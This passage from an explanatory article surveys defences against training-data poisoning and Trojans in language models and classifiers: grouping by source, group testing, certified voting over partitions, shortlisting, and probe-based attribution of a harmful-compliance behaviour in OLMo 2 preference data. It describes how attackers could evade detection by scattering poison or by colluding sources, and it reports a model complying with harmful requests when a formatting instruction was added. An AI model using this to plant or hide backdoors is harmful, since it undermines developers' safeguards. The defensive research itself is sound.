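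Grouping also required a reasonably large trusted set. In an experiment with 1,000 training examples, 200 of them poisoned, grouping needed at least 120 trusted examples to do better than no defence. With 280, the model was nearly as accurate as one trained without poisoned examples.

Liu and colleagues presented individual testing as a trade-off, but in most of these experiments the defender who tested examples individually trained more models and got a less accurate final model. The trade-off therefore doesn't always hold, although the data here was simple and each source was either entirely clean or entirely poisoned.

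### Judging a source without trusted data

Baracaldo and colleagues also describe a version for a defender with no trusted set. The defender sets aside half of each source's examples for evaluation. When testing a source, the defender leaves that source's examples out of both the training and evaluation data, so that the source can't influence its own assessment.

A simulation of 200 clean examples and 30 poisoned ones illustrates the problem. Removing the poison from only the training half lowered the measured accuracy from 82% to 78%, because the better model's predictions no longer matched the poisoned examples in the evaluation half. A defender would have concluded that the poisoned source was helpful. Removing the poison from both halves raised the accuracy from 82% to 93%. This is only an illustration with one bad source, and several bad sources could still support one another.

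### What grouping by source depends on

Grouping works best when a few sources contain most of the poisoned examples. An attacker who buys expired web domains puts many poisoned examples on a few domains, so a defender who groups web data by domain has a reasonable chance of noticing. But if an attacker posts comments on thousands of unrelated websites, every domain stays almost entirely clean, and removing one has little more effect on the Trojan than removing one document.

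The method of Baracaldo and colleagues also works only if the attack lowers accuracy, and they assumed an attacker who wants to make the model unusable. Like RONI, their method would probably keep a source of Trojan examples unless the defender already had a triggered input on which to compare the two models.

Sources can mask one another, just as examples can. Suppose five sources each supply 50 poisoned documents, and any 100 are enough to plant the Trojan. Removing any one source leaves 200, so the Trojan survives and every source looks harmless. Baracaldo and colleagues assumed that sources act independently and left collusion for future work.

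They also suggest reversing the test by starting with a model trained on trusted data and adding one source at a time. This would avoid masking if a single source held enough poison to plant the Trojan alone, but none of the five sources, with 50 documents each, would hold enough.

### How few group tests could be enough

A defender who knows nothing about the examples' sources could still form groups at random. Mathematicians have studied this problem under the name group testing. The usual example is a laboratory that looks for a rare infection by testing a mixture of many blood samples. A negative result clears every sample in the mixture.

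Suppose that d of N items are bad. *Non-adaptive probabilistic group testing with noisy measurements* (2011) states that any procedure that identifies them with an error probability of at most ε needs at least

(1 − ε) · d · log₂(N/d)

tests. The reason is that each test has two possible results and so provides at most one bit of information. There are at least (N/d)ᵈ ways to choose which d items are bad, and singling out one of them takes at least d · log₂(N/d) bits.

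For 250 poisoned documents among 260 million, the bound is about 5,000 tests, instead of 260 million. Good procedures can get fairly close to it. One approach repeatedly splits a group that tested positive in half to find a bad item. *Noisy Adaptive Group Testing via Noisy Binary Search* (2021) traces this approach to an algorithm by Hwang. If only one of the 260 million documents were poisoned, 28 tests would be enough.

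These numbers are attractive, but they depend on assumptions that training data doesn't satisfy.

The most important assumption in group testing is that one bad item makes the whole group test positive. A test provides the most information when it is equally likely to be positive or negative. With 250 poisoned documents, this means using groups of about 720,000 documents. Most of these groups would contain at most one poisoned document. In the attack that Souly and colleagues studied, even 100 poisoned documents were too few to plant the Trojan, so training on such a group would not plant it, and every test would be negative.

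Repeatedly splitting the corpus in half doesn't work either. Suppose, for simplicity, that the corpus contains 250 poisoned documents and the Trojan appears whenever a model trains on more than 100 of them. Each half contains about 125, so both halves test positive, but each quarter contains about 62, so all four test negative. The search then stops without identifying the poisoned documents.

The bound also assumes that every test result is correct. If each test independently has probability q of giving the wrong result, the same 2011 paper divides the bound by 1 − H(q), where H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) measures the uncertainty that the errors add. With q = 0.1, the 5,000 tests become about 9,400, and with q = 0.4, about 172,000. Tests that remove a small group from a large dataset could easily be wrong that often.

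Finally, the theory is about the number of tests, not the work each one takes. Adding more blood samples to a pool takes little extra work, but training on a larger group takes longer. A group would need to include 40% of the corpus to contain 100 poisoned documents on average, so 5,000 tests would take as much compute as about 2,000 full training runs.

*Group Testing* (2019), a monograph on the theory, covers noisy tests, restrictions on the tests, and prior information about which items are likely to be bad. Grouping training examples by source uses such information informally.

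### Voting instead of searching

A defender can also divide the data into groups without trying to find the poison. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed a method that limits how much harm a given number of poisoned examples can do:

1. Use a fixed rule that depends only on an example's content to assign each training example to one of k parts.
2. Train a separate model on each part.
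3. Give every new input to all k models and return the answer with the most votes.

An added example goes into only one part, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose 50 models classify a photograph, and 33 vote for "stop sign", 14 for "speed limit" and 3 for other signs. If an attacker makes nine of the 33 models vote for "speed limit" instead, "stop sign" still wins by 24 votes to 23. The prediction therefore has a certificate of nine, meaning that adding or removing any nine training examples provably can't change it. In general, the certificate is half the gap between the two leading answers, rounded down, with a small correction for ties. Changing an existing example counts as two changes, since the altered version may go into a different part.

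The guarantee holds whether or not the input contains a trigger, and it needs no trusted data. But it covers at most k/2 insertions or deletions, and each model trains on only 1/k of the data. The table shows Levine and Feizi's results on handwritten digits (MNIST), photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The third column gives the largest number of insertions or deletions for which at least half of the test images were both correctly classified and certified.

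| Dataset | Parts | Changes tolerated | Accuracy of the vote | Accuracy of one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 60,000 images | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% | 77.0% |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% | 49.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 images | 50 | 9 | 70.2% | 56.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 5 | 55.7% | 35.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | None | 44.5% | 23.2% |
| GTSRB, 39,209 images | 50 | 20 | 89.2% | 73.9% |
| GTSRB | 100 | 4 | 55.9% | 35.6% |

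Each model can learn to recognize handwritten digits from 20 examples, so the method can tolerate hundreds of changes. It tolerates only nine on CIFAR-10, and using more parts lowers that number because the models become inaccurate and their predictions differ. The results are much better if the attacker can change only labels, because every model can then learn from all the images and use only its own part's labels. With 1,000 parts, this version tolerated 392 changed labels on CIFAR-10 and was 89.0% accurate.

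*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) later improved the guarantees somewhat by using each training example in several models in a controlled way. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes an upper limit on how much poisoning any method can withstand. If the conjecture is true, voting among models that learn as efficiently as possible comes within a constant factor of that limit, so there may not be much more to gain.

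### Voting on larger datasets

Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tried the method on 1.28 million small ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. One model trained on all the data was 52.5% accurate. Splitting the data into three parts lowered accuracy to 35.9%, and splitting it into sixteen lowered it to 18.3%. Wang and Feizi used narrower networks for the smaller parts, so training all sixteen took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 for the single model, but classifying new images took about six to eight times as long.

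A certificate from sixteen parts covers at most eight changes, too few to be much use against a real attack. But the vote also weakened Trojans that used far more than eight poisoned images. The table shows the share of triggered images that the models assigned to the attacker's class.

| Trigger | Poisoned images | One model | Three parts | Sixteen parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black square, 16 × 16 pixels | 32 | 70.3% | 54.2% | 22.5% |
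| Black square, 16 × 16 pixels | 128 | 95.0% | 90.8% | 83.5% |
| One black pixel | 1,281 | 67.4% | 15.5% | 0.4% |
| One black pixel | 3,843 | 80.9% | 75.0% | 2.1% |

Wang and Feizi explain that each part has about the same fraction of poisoned images as the full dataset, but fewer of them. A model trained on only a few may memorise them without learning to respond to the trigger in other images. This fits Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share. If a Trojan takes more than 100 poisoned documents per model, splitting 250 among three models would usually leave each with too few. The attacker would have to plant more, but perhaps not in proportion to the number of parts. With the black square, about eight poisoned images per model were enough for a success rate of 83.5%.

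Certifying a language model against 250 poisoned documents would require splitting its training data into at least 500 parts. With a corpus of 260 billion tokens, the model for each part would train on 520 million tokens, less than a tenth of the smallest dataset in Souly and colleagues' main experiment. The method is more realistic for fine-tuning, where all the models can start from the same pretrained one.

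In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) did this with 50,000 examples of a model choosing which software tool to call. They split the examples into 500 parts and fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on each. For the median test case, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples to change the vote to a different valid tool call. The vote was for the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. The certificate doesn't show whether the original answer is right, and it doesn't cover poison in the pretraining data that all 500 models share.

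Running the 500 models one after another on a single GPU took 150 seconds per answer instead of 0.3. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made this about six times faster but lowered the median certificate to 163 and accuracy to 54%. In a separate test with 20 parts and real attacks that poisoned 10% of the preference data, voting lowered the attacks' success rate in every case, and reduced the highest rate for a single model from 48.9% to 5.7%.

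### The cost of a shortlist

A shortlist keeps the idea of testing examples individually but applies the expensive test to only a few of them. Suppose that a cheap score takes c₁ GPU-seconds per example, that the defender keeps the most suspicious fraction f, and that the expensive test takes c₂ GPU-seconds per example. For N examples, the total is

N·c₁ + f·N·c₂.

Suppose a dataset has 100 million examples, scoring each one takes 0.001 GPU-seconds, and testing one takes 60 GPU-seconds. If the scores are used to shortlist 0.1% of the examples, scoring takes about 28 GPU-hours and testing the 100,000 shortlisted examples takes about 1,670, for a total of about 1,700 GPU-hours. Testing all 100 million would take about 1.7 million GPU-hours. The assumed scoring time is close to what Huang and colleagues' outlier score took per image, though neither figure includes training the model that produces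 the representations.

A poisoned example has to be caught twice. If the score puts a share r₁ of the poisoned examples on the shortlist, and the expensive test flags a share r₂ of those, then

combined true positive rate = r₁ · r₂.

If each stage catches 90% of the poisoned examples it receives, the two together catch 81%. The second test, which takes more compute, can't recover examples the first-stage score missed, so the combined rate can't exceed r₁. The defender also has to measure r₂ on poisoned examples that reached the shortlist, because they may be easier or harder to detect than other poisoned examples. An attacker can try to evade either stage, and the first may be easier to evade.

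Besides reducing computation, shortlisting makes poisoned examples a much larger fraction of what is tested. If 250 of the 100 million examples are poisoned and the score puts 225 of them on the shortlist, the poisoned fraction rises from 0.00025% to about 0.2%. Suppose the compute-intensive test then catches 90% of the poisoned examples on the shortlist and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. It would flag about 200 poisoned examples and 1,000 clean ones, a precision of about 17%. On the full dataset, the same test would flag about a million clean examples.

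A developer who only wants a clean model could skip the compute-intensive test and delete the whole shortlist. This would lose 0.1% of the data and remove more of the poisoned examples than deleting only those the test confirms. The test is worth running when the developer needs to know which examples are poisoned, but a test that removes one example at a time can still miss poisoned examples because of masking.

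The bachelor's thesis *Detection and Mitigation of Data Poisoning in Machine Learning Classifiers* (Špác, 2026) combined RONI with a faster method in a filter called L2-RONI. L2 is the straight-line distance between two examples' features. The thesis tested the filter on support vector machines that detect malware, using two datasets and three attacks: random label flips, label flips on the examples furthest from the classifier's boundary, and a Trojan. Špác reports that the filter was faster than RONI alone and protected well against the second attack, even when more of the data was poisoned. That attack directly harms accuracy, which RONI can measure, so the result doesn't show that the filter would stop a Trojan.

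### Ranking 378,341 preference pairs

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) shows how a shortlist and a group test can work together on a real training set, the 378,341 preference pairs used to train OLMo 2, an open language model. Each pair has a prompt, a response the model should prefer and one it should avoid.

The model sometimes complied with harmful requests when the user added a harmless formatting instruction, such as "no more than 50 words", but nearly always refused the same requests without it. This behavior resembles a Trojan with a very common trigger, but nobody had planted it. It came from training pairs in which the preferred response complied with a harmful request and the other response refused.

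To rank the pairs, Xiao and Aranguri used the model from before preference training. For every pair, they subtracted the model's average activations on the rejected response from those on the preferred one. They did the same with harmful and harmless responses to 150 prompts that set off the behaviour, and averaged the results. A pair ranked highly if its difference pointed in the same direction as this average. They compared this ranking with rankings from LESS, the gradient method, and from a language model that judged how toxic the responses were.

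They then removed the top-ranked pairs all at once, repeated the preference training, and measured how often the new model complied with harmful requests that included a formatting instruction. The rate was 7.6% with no pairs removed.

| Ranking | Cost | 3,000 pairs removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | – | 6.8% | 8.2% | 6.7% |
| Activation differences | $30 | 5.1% | 3.3% | 2.9% |
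| LESS | $320 | 3.8% | 3.1% | 5.8% |
| Language-model judge | $500 | 3.5% | 3.9% | 3.6% |

All three rankings did better than random removal, which shows that they found pairs contributing to the behaviour. Removing these pairs had little effect on scores for mathematics and following instructions. The rates after random removal differed by about 1.5 percentage points, so small differences between the rankings may be due to chance.

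Checking a ranking took one training run per group of pairs instead of one per pair. Removing thousands of pairs together also avoids masking, because the remaining bad pairs may be too few to sustain the behaviour. But the result doesn't show which of the 30,000 pairs were responsible.

Xiao and Aranguri also tried grouping pairs by source. Twenty language models had written the responses, and some of them had written an unusually large share of the preferred responses in the top 3,000 pairs. Removing all the pairs from the four most over-represented models lowered the harmful rate to between 1.2% and 3.3%, depending on the ranking method. The lowest of these rates was below any achieved by removing individually ranked pairs. They used the ranking, which took little compute, to choose which sources to test, so they didn't have to retrain without each of the twenty.

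The rankings needed examples of the behaviour, but Xiao and Aranguri found it without knowing what to look for. They took a random sample of real user prompts, compared the model's responses before and after preference training, and grouped the changes by which training pairs they resembled. A person then inspected the groups. This method could reveal a Trojan whose trigger turns up in ordinary prompts, as formatting instructions do, but not one with a secret trigger, which a random sample of prompts would almost certainly not contain.
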